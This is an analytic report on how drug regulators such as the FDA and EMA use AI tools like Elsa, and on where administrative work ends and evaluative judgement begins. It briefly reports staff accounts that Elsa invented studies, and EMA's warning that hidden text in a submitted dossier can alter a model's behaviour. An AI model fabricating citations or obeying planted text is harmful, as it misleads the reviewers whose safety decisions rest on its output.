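# Administrative and Evaluative Uses of AI in Regulatory Agencies

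## Which parts of a regulator's work are administrative and which are evaluative?

Regulatory agencies decide whether companies may sell a medicine, use a chemical, add a substance to food or run a nuclear reactor. A typical decision begins with a dossier, the data and documents that an applicant submits, and ends with an official's signature. Agency scientists (called reviewers, or assessors in some countries) read, check, calculate and argue, while other staff handle the paperwork. Agencies now give both groups AI tools that search, sort, summarise and draft. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, launched an internal tool named Elsa in June 2025. Most agencies say that scientific judgement stays with their staff.

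An administrative use of AI finds, formats, routes or restates material, and a person can check its output against a source or a fixed rule. An evaluative use produces output about what the evidence shows, how good the evidence is, or what the agency should do about it. Discretion is narrower than evaluation, because it is the authority to choose among outcomes that the law and the evidence both permit. A reviewer who asks whether a drug damaged a patient's liver is evaluating, but has no discretion over the answer, since the drug either caused the damage or did not. An official who may either approve the drug with a warning or ask for another trial has discretion.

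Many of the newer tools rest on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. An AI agent is a system, usually built around an LLM, that carries out a chain of steps (search a database, run some code, write up the result) with little human direction. A hallucination is a fluent statement or citation from an LLM that has no basis in its sources. Developers try to reduce hallucinations with retrieval, in which software first searches a set of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model, which drafts its answer from them. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models in Health*, a paper about AI medical devices, point out that an LLM's output can differ between runs even at its least random setting, and that researchers have measured the frequency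 of hallucinations poorly. Running the tool a second time is therefore a weak check, and someone has to compare the output with the source.

### One application, from receipt to appeal

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the FDA a new drug application. The FDA's *What information is provided to sponsors during the human drug product application* divides the process into five phases: filing and planning, review, a meeting of outside advisers, regulatory action, and the steps that follow that action.

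According to FDA slides on intake, staff first receive the electronic file, then validate, categorise and route it. The FDA has enforced a standard electronic format for these applications since May 2017, so a program can check whether a file follows it.

The FDA next has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review, under eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, the online text of the federal rules. Some grounds for refusal can be checked without scientific training, such as a missing application form, an untranslated page, or the lack of a statement on whether a laboratory study followed good-practice rules. Other grounds require that training. FDA's *Good Review Practice* (2013), a staff manual revised in October 2025, says staff must refuse applications too badly organised for an efficient review. They must also refuse an application that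 relies on one clinical trial if the FDA and the company had earlier agreed that it needed more than one and the company's justification is inadequate. Deciding whether the justification is adequate requires judgment. Reviewers in each discipline sort the defects into those the company could easily fix and those it could not, then make a recommendation to the division director or another designated official, who decides.

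The FDA has some discretion even here. Under the rule, it "may" refuse an application that lacks a form but "will" refuse one for a product that belongs under a different licensing statute. A company that disagrees with a refusal can request an informal conference within 30 days and afterwards insist that the agency file the application over protest.

The review itself starts from the record. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires the applicant to submit reports of every investigation it sponsored and any other pertinent information it has obtained from any source. Reviewers can check whether the applicant did so by searching the literature themselves. They then need the numbers in comparable form. Copying a count of headaches from a trial report into a safety table has one right answer, but the table can be designed in more than one way. FDA policy treats its standard safety tables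 and figures as examples for reviewers to adapt to the study design and to any safety issues that arise.

A regulator may summarise evidence and judge it in the same document. FDA's *Clinical Review Template* (2004), since revised, defined the clinical review as a comprehensive summary and analysis of the clinical data that also includes the reviewer's own conclusions about effectiveness and safety. Statistical re-analysis also mixes administrative and evaluative work. A reviewer who repeats the company's calculation has a known result to check against, but one who changes the patient group does not. According to ComplianceOnline's *New Drug Application*, a vendor's guide and so weak evidence of agency practice, a medical reviewer may test a drug's effect in a subgroup that the company did not analyse, or disagree about which patients should count and rerun the analysis on a different group.

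Whether a drug caused an adverse event (a harmful event during treatment, whatever its cause) is a harder matter. FDA slides on drug labelling describe the decision as "based on judgment" and list seven factors without giving them weights:

- how often reports of the event occur
- whether its rate exceeds the rate on placebo
- how far it rises with dose
- whether it fits the drug's pharmacology
- its timing relative to treatment
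- what happened when patients stopped the drug and took it again
- whether related drugs cause it

The agency discourages reliance on the opinions of the doctors who ran the trial. FDA guidance on the same part of the label adds that the judgement of reviewers and applicants remains "critical" in deciding whether and how to present a reaction.

Regulators use these findings to make two larger judgements. In a weight-of-evidence judgement, they consider the studies' quality and relevance as well as their number. In a benefit–risk assessment, they judge whether a product's expected benefits justify its expected harms for its intended users. The federal rules allow for both. Because drugs and their uses vary so much, the FDA must apply the statutory standards flexibly and use its "scientific judgment" about the kind and quantity of data a particular drug needs.

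The agency and the company must then agree on the label, apart from minor editorial changes, before approval. FDA's *NDAs/BLAs/Efficacy Supplements* (2002), a manual on taking the final action, shows how closely clerical and scientific work are connected at this stage. A project manager drafts the action letter and compiles the supporting file; the 2016 revision specifies coloured sheets between documents and no staples. A team leader who disagrees with the first reviewer writes a second review explaining the difference. The division director also writes a review, and if the office director makes the decision, he or she records why he or she agrees or disagrees with the team. Either the division director or the office director signs the letter.

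The FDA's rules for disputes with applicants make a similar distinction between administrative and evaluative work. Under the eCFR, "administrative and procedural" disputes, such as those over slow replies or trouble scheduling meetings, go to an ombudsman. Scientific and medical disputes go up through the division, office and center directors, and the FDA may bring in outside experts.

On these procedures, the likely mistakes and the people placed to notice them line up roughly as follows.

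| Step | What a mistake looks like | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt and routing | The file lands in the wrong division | The staff who receive it, quickly |
| Completeness check | A gap slips through, or a reviewable application bounces | Reviewers who reach the gap; the applicant, who can protest |
| Literature search | A relevant study never appears | Someone who repeats the search differently or already knows the study |
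| Data extraction | 12 events become 21 | Anyone who opens the trial report |
| Summary | Every sentence is true but a worrying result is missing | Someone who has read the original |
| Statistical re-analysis | A coding error, or a poor choice of patient group | Anyone who reruns the code; for the patient group, another specialist |
| Cause of an adverse event | A drug effect passes for coincidence, or the reverse | A second medical reviewer, or nobody until many more patients take the drug |
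| Weight of evidence | A weak study counts for as much as a strong one | Team leaders and outside advisers, by argument |
| Benefit–risk assessment | The agency accepts a harm that patients would refuse, or refuses one they would accept | Patients, doctors and advisers, though data alone may not settle it |
| Labelling | A wrong dose, or a warning too weak for the evidence | The applicant, for the dose; specialists, for the warning |
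| Decision memo | The reasons do not fit the reviews, or skip a dissent | The reviewers, if they see the draft; outside readers after disclosure |
| Appeal | Managers repeat the first reviewer's error | The next level up, or an outside expert |

Safety analyses may lack a second reviewer. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, quoted the FDA's Unger as saying that medical officers were "pretty much on their own" in these analyses, since statisticians had taken no part in them until recently. A working group was trying to improve this, and practice may well have changed. But if only one person looks closely at a question, and a tool shapes that person's view, there is no independent check on the tool.

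### Three tests for the boundary

No single date separates administrative work from evaluative work, because staff begin making judgements during the 60-day completeness check and clerical work continues until the letter goes out. Each task therefore has to be classified separately, and there are three plausible ways to do this.

One way to separate them is by the kind of task. Finding, formatting, routing and restating are administrative, while interpreting, appraising and recommending are evaluative. This test is the easiest to write into a policy, but also the easiest to get around, because whoever describes the tool chooses the verb. Ong and colleagues discuss software that turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note. The model must interpret clinical data to write the note, and it may suggest medical information that influences the next doctor, even though the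 task sounds like typing. In their reading, such a product is not a medical device under US law, which exempts software for administrative support and for displaying data, but it probably is one in the United Kingdom and possibly one in the European Union.

Another test is whether the output has a right answer that a person can check now, with the materials at hand. A transcribed number does, and so does the presence of a form. The cause of a patient's liver failure has a right answer in principle, but the reviewer cannot look it up, and the benefit–risk balance may not have a single right answer. Some outputs are easy to check only in part. A reader can confirm each sentence of a summary against the source in minutes, but has to read the whole source to know what the summary left out.

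The remaining test is influence, or how much the final decision would change if the output were different. A formatting slip doesn't affect the decision, but a different view of the main trial may reverse it. Influence is independent of the other two tests, since an output can be easy to check and still determine the decision. For example, if a program wrongly reports that a required section is missing and nobody checks, the application goes no further.

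The three tests give the same result for many steps. Confirming that a foreign-language report has an English translation attached is clerical work, the result can be checked, and it seldom decides the outcome once someone asks for the missing pages. Benefit–risk assessment is evaluative on all three tests.

Whether choosing studies for an analysis counts as administrative or evaluative depends on whether we judge it by the kind of task, by how easily it can be checked, or by its influence on the result. As a task, it looks like sorting. How easily it can be checked depends on the criteria. Anyone can confirm whether a study meets "randomised, adults only, at least 24 weeks", but not whether it is of "adequate quality". The choice can also influence the result more than any other step. Suppose that four trials of a drug recorded liver injuries. Three of them lasted 24 weeks or more and together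 found 6 injuries among 1,500 treated patients, or 0.4%. The fourth lasted 20 weeks and found 12 among 500. If the rate on placebo was 0.4% throughout, the three longer trials show no excess, but adding the fourth raises the rate on the drug to 18 in 2,000, or 0.9%, more than double the placebo rate. A tool that excluded the fourth trial would have applied the 24-week rule correctly, so checking its work against the rule would not show whether the rule itself was a mistake.

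It seems best to split the step in two. Applying a written, unambiguous criterion is administrative. Writing the criterion and deciding borderline cases are evaluative, because both require a judgment about which evidence should count. The more influence a task has, the more carefully someone should check the result, whether the task is administrative or evaluative. An AI agent makes this split harder to maintain, because a single instruction to "review the liver data" can lead it to search for, select, extract and summarize evidence without a person ever seeing the criterion it used.

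Human reviewers also have limited discretion in such choices. Under FDA's *Good Review Practices*, they may depart from the agency's standard methods only if they justify doing so and a supervisor agrees.

### The 1983 line between assessing risk and managing it

Regulators have tried to draw a similar line before. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its sister agencies began to regulate chemicals based on predicted rather than observed harm, and critics accused them of letting policy influence the science. Congress then asked for a study, which the FDA paid for and a committee of scientists, lawyers and policy specialists wrote. Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, traces the study to worries about policy bias in the interpretation of animal experiments.

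The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment means using the available facts to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard. It has up to four parts: whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with dose, how much exposure people get, and a description of the resulting risk with its uncertainties. Risk management means weighing the policy options and choosing one, taking account of cost, engineering and politics.

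Some reformers wanted to move assessment to an organisation separate from the officials who regulate. The committee advised against this because it thought that the basic problem was a lack of data, which reorganising would not fix, and that assessors and managers needed to talk to each other. D. Warner North, a committee member, later told a workshop that the report had "advocated conceptual distinction, not separation" (National Research Council, *Issues in Risk Assessment*, 1993).

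The main objection to the line between risk assessment and risk management is that assessment already contains policy choices, and the best evidence for this is in the 1983 report. The committee listed 25 points in the first part of an assessment, and 13 in the second, where the data run out and the assessor must choose among scientifically plausible options. These choices include whether a positive study should outweigh a comparable negative one, whether benign tumours count, and which of several data sets should supply the dose curve. The committee wrote that policy considerations "inevitably affect, and perhaps determine" some of these choices. It called these considerations "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the wider social and economic questions of risk management.

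In one of its examples, scientists had used three mathematical models to estimate the dose of dimethylnitrosamine, a carcinogen, that would cause cancer in one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a 90-fold range. A regulator who wants to err on the side of safety has a reason to prefer the low figures, but that reason comes from the consequences of being wrong (philosophers call this inductive risk) rather than from evidence about how the chemical affects rats. Jasanoff observes that the EPA often had to choose between competing methods, such as those for measuring a rat's exposure to formaldehyde, before researchers had settled on one.

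The distinction is still useful despite the objection, but less can be inferred from it. An agency could keep AI out of every decision about what to permit and still let it make evaluative choices, because so many of those choices are made during assessment. The line between administrative and evaluative use therefore has to come earlier in the process than the 1983 line and divide the scientific work itself.

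The committee's own remedy was the inference guideline, in which an agency chooses publicly and in advance among plausible methods, such as which model to use at low doses. The people who write the guideline make the contested judgement, and applying it becomes rule-following that a person can check and a machine might do. Their judgement can also become outdated. North complained that agencies kept using simple default assumptions, suitable for screening, in major regulatory decisions, and rarely used their freedom to depart from them when better science was available. Noticing that a case calls for an exception is evaluative work that a guideline cannot replace.

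## How does the US Food and Drug Administration use AI, and what does it reserve for people?

The FDA introduced its AI tools as a way to reduce paperwork. Within a year, its officials were also describing uses in toxicology, in choosing facilities for shorter inspections, and in letters to companies about their advertising. They have said throughout that people make the agency's decisions. The agency can still use AI in evaluation, because reviewers do most of that work before anyone makes a decision.

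### From a pilot to an agency-wide tool

In May 2025 the FDA announced that its scientific reviewers had completed a pilot of generative AI. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said he was "blown away" by its success and told all the agency's centers (its divisions for drugs, food, tobacco and so on) to adopt a common system by 30 June. The agency did not publish an error rate with the announcement, name the products involved or say how many reviewers took part.

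The FDA launched Elsa on 2 June. According to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025), the agency built it on a part of Amazon's cloud service meant for sensitive government data. The FDA described Elsa as a tool for reading, writing and summarising that could summarise adverse events, compare drug labels and write database code. In the same announcement, it said staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical protocols (the plans for trials) and to identify "high-priority inspection targets". Choosing whom to inspect involves more than reading and writing, so staff were already using Elsa for more than the FDA's description covered when it launched.

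In July 2025, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa, the agency's AI tool, had invented studies. Their accounts are good evidence that Elsa hallucinated, but they can't show how often. Invented studies are easier to catch than misdescribed ones, because a reviewer who looks for an invented study won't find it, while only someone who reads a real study will notice that Elsa misdescribed it. Ten months later, in *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, the law firm Hogan Lovells still considered it unclear how far Elsa invents citations or misrepresents findings.

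On 1 December 2025 the FDA gave all its employees access to AI agents, as Mendez reported in *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (2025). The FDA's listed tasks included meeting management, pre-market reviews, inspections and "review validation". Use was voluntary, and staff had two months to build agents for a demonstration day in January. The agency did not explain what "review validation" involves. It could mean clerical work, such as confirming that a review contains every required heading, or part of the team leader's job, such as judging whether the reviewer's conclusions follow from the data.

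On 6 May 2026 the FDA launched Elsa 4.0 together with a data platform named HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data). Elsa 4.0 runs on Google's cloud and can analyse numbers, draw charts, generate documents and turn scanned pages into searchable text. Staff can also build custom agents in it. Officials explained the system at the 2026 annual conference of the Food and Drug Law Institute, and much of the public detail on specific uses comes from two law firms' accounts of that meeting, one by Hogan Lovells and the other Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026). Both accounts are second-hand, and both firms write for companies that the FDA regulates, but the accounts agree where they overlap.

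Makary resigned later that month. According to the Associated Press's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches*, he left after months of complaints from industry lobbyists. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, described conflicts with the administration over vaping and abortion, and a backlash over vaccines. These disputes had little to do with AI, but Makary had been its main sponsor at the agency. By late July, Jeremy Walsh, the chief AI officer, and Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, had also left, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026).

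Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, said that AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official for AI policy who now works at the research company Parexel, said it was "unclear now what the leadership and governance structure are". RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI* reports that the agency has also named a deputy commissioner for technology and AI. This appointment should again put one senior person in charge.

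FDA staff may use AI in an "assistive capacity" in reviews, inspections and investigations, and two councils oversee and support its use, according to *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026), a summary by the law firm Keller and Heckman. On 16 November 2026, the FDA updated its public account of how it uses AI. The update uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence" in their public documents. The FDA says the new term covers the same technologies.

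The councils were more than a year old by then. Akin Gump's *FDA Announces AI Councils Amid Calls for Greater Agency Transparency* (2025) described the plan for them in July 2025, and Karlin-Smith's *New US FDA AI Councils Will Focus On Internal, External Policy* (2025) dated the announcement to 28 August. One council deals with the FDA's own use of AI, and the other with policy on AI in the products the agency regulates, which has little bearing on how a reviewer uses Elsa.

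### What changed when Elsa moved on top of the agency's data

In earlier versions of Elsa, reviewers found a document, uploaded it into a chat and asked a question about it. The FDA has begun connecting Elsa to HALO, which merges more than 40 of the agency's systems for applications and submissions, so that staff can query the data directly. Walsh said in the May announcement that Elsa now "sits on top of our data" and would "soon" become the main way into the agency's systems, so the transition was not complete when he spoke.

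According to Skadden, Mantha said the connection combines retrieval with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for an AI model to request data from outside systems. A reviewer types a question, the software fetches passages or records from the connected sources, and the model drafts an answer from them. The agency doesn't have to retrain the model on companies' confidential data, and it can keep a record of the sources the model used for each answer.

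The main difference for the reviewer is who selects the evidence. A reviewer who uploads three trial reports knows that the answer rests on those three, but one who asks Elsa a question about everything the agency holds leaves the selection to the search software. In Section 1's example of four trials, a 24-week rule excluded the shortest trial, which had most of the liver injuries. A search could miss the same trial without any rule, perhaps because its report uses an unusual term for liver damage or exists only as a poor scan. The record would then list three genuine reports, and every sentence in the answer would match one of them. Someone would have to search another way, or already know about the fourth trial, to discover that it was missing.

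There is also a good case for the new arrangement. Reviewers who gather documents by hand miss things too, and a search across 40 systems may turn up an old report that nobody on the team remembers. According to Skadden, the FDA hopes to get analyses that would previously have taken weeks or months, or that staff would never have done. The agency could find out whether reviewers now miss more or less than before by having experienced staff search the same dossiers without the tool and comparing the results.

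The FDA may not use one company's application to inform its review of another's, and Skadden warns that a tool able to query all submissions could weaken this confidentiality barrier in ways that are hard to detect. The older systems kept some files apart only because they were clumsy to use. Officials quoted by Hogan Lovells say HALO's data are "compartmentalized and segmented by center". This would stop a food scientist from opening a drug application, but companies with rival drugs normally apply to the same center, so keeping their files apart requires finer controls.

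The change also makes the tool harder to decline. In December the FDA called its agents "entirely optional", but a reviewer can more easily decline a separate chatbot than one that has become the usual way to reach the files. Hogan Lovells similarly compares the new Elsa to infrastructure that could change how information reaches reviewers.

### Sorting the reported uses

Section 1 proposed three tests for telling administrative from evaluative work: the kind of task, whether a person can check the output now, and how far the output influences the decision. The table applies them to the uses that the FDA and the law firms describe. Hogan Lovells' *How FDA itself is using AI* describes one of these, a pilot in which software scans thousands of pages of a submission for contradictions and for "high-impact data" that need an expert's attention. The ratings are judgements based on brief public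 descriptions, and a closer look at the tools could change some of them.

| Reported use | Kind of task | Can a person check it now? | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing drug labels | Finding differences | Yes, side by side | Low, unless it misses a dose or warning |
| Writing database code | Formatting | Mostly, by running it on known data | Usually low |
| Scanning a submission | Finding, with some judgement of importance | What it flags, yes; what it passes over, no | High if reviewers read mainly the flagged parts |
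| Summarising adverse events | Restating and selecting | Each sentence, yes; omissions, only by reading the reports | High |
| Reviewing a trial protocol | Depends on the question | A missing item, yes; a poor design, no | High |
| Assessing toxicity from the literature | Interpreting | No | High |
| Identifying low-risk facilities | Predicting | Only by inspecting them fully | High |
| Letters on promotional claims | Comparing and interpreting | A claim against the label, yes; a misleading impression, no | High, though the company can reply |

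Label comparison is the clearest administrative use because a reviewer can check whether two versions of a label differ at a given line. Deciding whether a difference matters to patients is a further step, and the FDA has claimed only that its AI tool, Elsa, makes the comparison faster.

Adverse-event summaries are harder to classify. The FDA says they "support safety profile assessments", which suggests that a reviewer reads the summary and then forms a view of the drug's safety. If the summary leaves out a cluster of fainting episodes, the reviewer may never ask about fainting. Safety analyses may have no second reviewer (see section 1), so an omission could get further through the review undetected than the same omission in an efficacy table that a statistician also examines.

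The FDA has said that Elsa speeds up protocol reviews, but not which part of the review it speeds up. That could include clerical checks, such as whether a protocol states its main outcome and the number of patients, or questions that require an expert, such as whether the outcome measures something patients care about and whether the trial will run long enough to detect harm. The distinction matters because a flaw missed at this stage may expose volunteers to needless risk and weaken the evidence that reviewers receive years later.

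The FDA's use of AI in toxicology is evaluative on all three tests. Steven Musser, the associate commissioner for human food research, told the conference that AI helps staff use published papers to assess whether substances are more or less toxic. He also warned that it counts studies without judging their quality. Toxicologists can correct for this if they treat the output as a reading list, but if they treat it as a preliminary finding, they leave part of the assessment to the tool.

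When AI helps select facilities for inspection, wrongly marking one as low risk can be worse than wrongly marking one as high priority. Elsa's launch announcement mentioned identifying high-priority inspection targets. If the tool wrongly gives a clean factory high priority, inspectors waste some time there and find little. In May 2026 the FDA announced a pilot of one-day inspections and said that AI helps to identify low-risk facilities suitable for them. Inspectors would spend less time at a dirty factory wrongly marked as low risk, so they would be less likely to discover the mistake. The short visit may even produce a clean record that makes the facility look safer the next time. The FDA could estimate how often this happens by sending full inspection teams to a random sample of the "low-risk" facilities.

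The FDA sends untitled letters and warning letters to companies whose advertising, in its view, breaks the rules. Skadden reports that officials had publicly denied using AI for enforcement or external communications, but acknowledged at the conference that they used it in connection with these letters. It is unclear whether the tool finds the advertisements, analyses the claims or drafts the text. Finding advertisements would be a sorting task, but deciding whether one misleads doctors requires a judgement about how people will read it, and a company that receives a letter has good reason to ask who made that judgement. Tiffany Branch, who directs the office that handles management and enterprise services, conceded that AI, like human reviewers, brings its own biases to such work.

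An AI tool's influence also depends on how many cases it handles. The FDA's tobacco center has authorised vaping products from five companies and rejected millions of other applications, according to the Associated Press. In May 2026 its acting director announced steps to make reviews more efficient (Koplow, *CTP Acting Director Statement*, 2026). Whether or not those steps include AI, a center with that many applications has an obvious use for automated completeness checks, but one wrong rule in such a check could turn away thousands of applications before a scientist saw them.

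The food program plans to use AI for more tasks but has published no timetable. Keller and Heckman list import screening, detecting safety signals in adverse-event reports, analysing nutrition labels, and detecting contaminants and allergens. Analysing a nutrition label can be close to arithmetic, but a safety signal is a pattern that may or may not mean a product is harming people, so someone must decide how strong a pattern has to be before staff investigate it.

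### What officials say people still do

The FDA's statements about human responsibility have become slightly less firm over time. When it released the agents in December 2025, it told the news site Stat that they would not make regulatory decisions or replace human judgement, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA doubles down on its push into AI*. At the conference in May 2026, officials described the approach as "human in the lead" and said that AI was not making regulatory decisions "today". According to Hogan Lovells, the officials would not rule out AI making such decisions in the future. The two statements may have come from different officials, and the agency's policy may not have changed. In the November pages, the agency returns to the more cautious wording that AI outputs inform the food staff's scientific analysis and do not replace it.

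Some of the limits are specific enough that an outsider could check whether they still apply. Officials said that inspectors cannot currently rely on AI in real time during a site visit, and Musser described an inspection driven entirely by AI as theoretical. "Human in the lead" is harder to check because it would cover both a reviewer who reads every source before opening Elsa's summary and one who reads only the summary and accepts it because it seems plausible.

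The promise that AI makes no regulatory decisions has a similar weakness, since it depends on what the FDA counts as a decision. An approval clearly counts, but a toxicity assessment might not, even if the approval depends on it. Choosing a one-day inspection over a full one might not count either.

The FDA made its most demanding commitment when it said in the Elsa 4.0 announcement that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". This is easy for a label comparison. When an answer draws on dozens of merged systems, verifying all the inputs would mean at least reading the passages the search returned, and probably also checking for what it missed. Verifying the analytic process is harder, because an LLM's written explanation of its answer may not describe how it produced that answer. The agency has not explained how much checking it expects for each kind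 of task, how staff should record it, or what happens when they run out of time. All of these statements come from announcements and conference remarks, which a new commissioner can revise more easily than a regulation.

### The figures for adoption and time saved

The best-known claim comes from Jinzhong Liu, a deputy director in the FDA's drug center, who said of the 2025 pilot that the technology let him perform review tasks "in minutes that used to take three days". His account carries some weight because he is a scientist describing his own work. But the FDA did not identify the tasks, publish timings from other reviewers, or say whether the minutes included checking the output. It also chose his testimonial for a press release about the tool's success.

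Officials at the 2026 conference said that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance documents, regulatory history and submissions. If AI eliminated all of that work and nobody had to check the results, a review would take half as long. If instead the tool removed four-fifths of the gathering and checking its output took 15% of the original review time, a review would take 75% as long as before (50% for the other work, 10% for the remaining gathering and 15% for checking). Saving a quarter of the time would still be valuable to an agency with a queue of applications, but it is a much smaller reduction than Liu's figure of three days cut to minutes.

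Branch said that AI had made processing public-records requests roughly 85% more efficient. This could mean that each request takes 85% less time, or that staff complete 85% more requests in the same hours, which would reduce the time per request by about 46%.

Figures for AI adoption at the FDA are hard to compare. In December 2025 the FDA said that more than 70% of its staff voluntarily used Elsa, according to internal data. In April 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a congressional committee that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools to accelerate drug approvals, according to Hogan Lovells. The first figure covers all staff and one tool, while the second covers only reviewers and any AI tool, so they do not show that use of Elsa grew. Neither figure distinguishes someone who once asked for help with an email from someone who relies on AI summaries for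 every safety review.

Only one of the published figures comes from an outside organisation. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, found that the number of AI uses reported by the FDA rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, according to Bilodeau. Because the center relied on the agency's own reports, part of the increase may reflect more thorough reporting. The count also does not measure whether the tools save time or make mistakes.

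Nobody outside the government appears to have tested the claims about speed or measured Elsa's error rate on real review work. The FDA has an automated system for comparing LLM outputs with its own datasets, and publishing those results would be a start. Testing the time savings would require timing reviewers on comparable work with and without Elsa, including the time they spend checking its output.

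## Where have other regulators drawn the line?

The FDA has made many of its promises about Elsa in announcements and conference remarks. Medicines regulators in Europe and southern Africa have put more in writing, including guidance for staff, lists of tools, and a validation study with a count of one tool's mistakes. They broadly agree with the FDA that people should make the decisions, but they differ in what they let a tool do beforehand. They rarely name tasks that a tool may not do.

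### The European principles of 2024

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union together with national agencies. In August 2024, it published *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* for staff across this network who use general-purpose LLMs. Under these principles, staff should protect the data they put into a model, check its output, keep learning how to use the tools, and know whom to tell when something goes wrong.

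EMA's most concrete advice is about inputs. Staff should find out whether their agency controls the model or an outside company might reuse what they type, and they should keep trade secrets and personal data out of their prompts. EMA also warns that a document may contain hidden text that changes the model's behaviour when someone pastes it in. This risk matters more to a regulator than to most offices, since nearly everything in a dossier comes from a company that wants its product approved.

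EMA tells staff to review every AI output and to avoid automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when other available information shows it to be wrong. How closely they should review an output depends on whether the task is "straightforward and low risk or knowledge-based and sensitive". This resembles the influence test in section 1, because the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm get the closest checking. It also relies on the user to classify the task correctly. An assessor who thinks of summarising as clerical work will probably check a summary only lightly.

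EMA suggests asking the model to use only the files provided and to quote exact sentences from them. This makes it easy to catch invented evidence, but not omissions. EMA also suggests asking the model to confirm its own answer, but this is a weak check, as is running the tool twice.

EMA warns that an LLM may not have been trained on the information needed to answer a regulator's question, because many of those questions are new, such as those about new active substances. This matters for evaluative work because, when no regulator has assessed a molecule before, the most relevant text may be the applicant's own.

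The principles do not name any decision that only people may make. EMA recommends that each agency "consider" defining its permitted uses, so two national agencies could follow the same principles and allow different uses. *EMA, HMA publish large language model principles for regulators* (Al-Faruque, 2024) described the document as guidance for staff using LLMs "to make regulatory decisions". EMA's examples are more modest, such as drafting emails, translating and summarising long articles, but no rule in the document excludes the broader use that Al-Faruque described.

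### What Europe has added since

IEU Monitoring (2024), relaying EMA's announcement, said the principles would be regularly updated. EMA's web page *Artificial intelligence* still listed them in June 2026, and most of the changes have come through other documents and projects.

In January 2026, EMA and the FDA jointly issued ten AI principles for drug sponsors, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*. According to EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026), the yearly report of the group that coordinates data and AI policy across the network, the principles will also guide regulators as they steer companies and academics. The principles concern the evidence that companies produce with AI. They do not replace the 2024 text, which an assessor still has to consult to find out whether an LLM may draft part of a review.

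The network's plans for shared tools will probably affect assessors more. In 2025 the steering group adopted a framework and a catalogue so that agencies can see and reuse one another's tools. It also held workshops with national agencies and collected 61 possible uses of AI. According to EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026), the network will support two groups of these uses with a collection of tested prompts that staff in any agency can use. The first group is drafting and summarising, and the second is validation and quality assurance.

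Like the inference guidelines that the 1983 committee recommended, a shared prompt lets specialists argue about the method in advance. But a prompt can contain a scientific choice that its users don't notice. For example, a prompt for "serious adverse events that investigators considered related to treatment" will produce a summary that leaves out events the investigators dismissed, and an assessor may want to see those. An error in a shared prompt could also affect reviews in many countries rather than a single review. Publishing the prompts would let outside specialists look for such choices. EMA has so far described the catalogue of tools as a way to improve transparency within the network.

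### What the European tools do

EMA and the national agencies use AI mainly to search documents, help staff with everyday writing and automate processes. In March 2024, EMA introduced Scientific Explorer, which lets assessors search for earlier cases by medicine, disease or keyword. The tool first covered the scientific advice that EMA gives to companies, and since March 2026 it has also covered initial applications to market human medicines. Finding an earlier case is administrative work, but deciding whether it applies to the new medicine is evaluative.

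The Finnish Medicines Agency (Fimea) has stated an unusually clear limit for a similar tool. According to EMA's *2024 AI Observatory* (2025), a list of tools compiled in May 2025, Fimea's LLM searches public and confidential regulatory documents and returns an answer with links to them. Staff are to use the linked documents, not the answer, as their reference. A manager could check compliance by looking at what a review cites. The rule doesn't help when the search misses a relevant document.

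The Swedish Medical Products Agency offers regulators throughout the EU a "toolbox" of varied tools. Some match a document with relevant guidelines or search product information. Another compares the appearance of drug packages, so that patients and pharmacists are less likely to confuse two medicines. REGULUS, which the agency added in 2025, processes documents and answers regulatory questions. SCHEMA maps chemical structures so that assessors can apply safety data on known molecules to a new one that resembles them. An assessor can check whether two structures are alike, but a toxicologist needs to judge whether the safety data apply, because small chemical differences can change how toxic a molecule is.

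Sweden also uses AI for triage, which means sorting cases by apparent risk or priority. Its model flags reports of suspected side effects that arrived labelled "non-serious" but that an assessor would probably upgrade to "serious". The tool was in production by May 2025. The harm from a missed report depends on how staff handle the reports the model does not flag. If they eventually read them all, a miss causes a delay, but if they skim or skip them, the label may never be corrected.

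EMA's own pilots in 2025 went further towards evaluation. One used AI to help staff decide which safety signals to review first. Another, named AERGIA, performed "automated adjudication of adverse reactions". It is unclear from EMA's one-line description whether this meant deciding if a passage describes an adverse reaction, which a reader can check, or if a drug caused the reaction, which is among the harder judgements in medicine. The agency listed both pilots under "personal productivity or automating processes and system", alongside a tool that extracts data from invoices.

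Even a change of wording can raise the same problem. Citeline's *EMA Explores Using AI Language Models To Refine Oncology Guidance* reported that EMA was considering LLMs to make its guideline on cancer medicines easier to read. Rewriting for readability can be more than an administrative task, because companies design trials around such guidelines. If a model shortened "should normally include" to "should include", the sentence would be clearer but the requirement would be stricter, so someone who knows the reason for each qualification has to compare the two versions.

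EMA's 2025 list gives the status of many of the tools but no error rates. The agency partly acknowledges this gap in its later report, where it calls for more research investment in AI tools for regulatory assessment, including methods to validate and audit them.

### South Africa's tool for generic medicines

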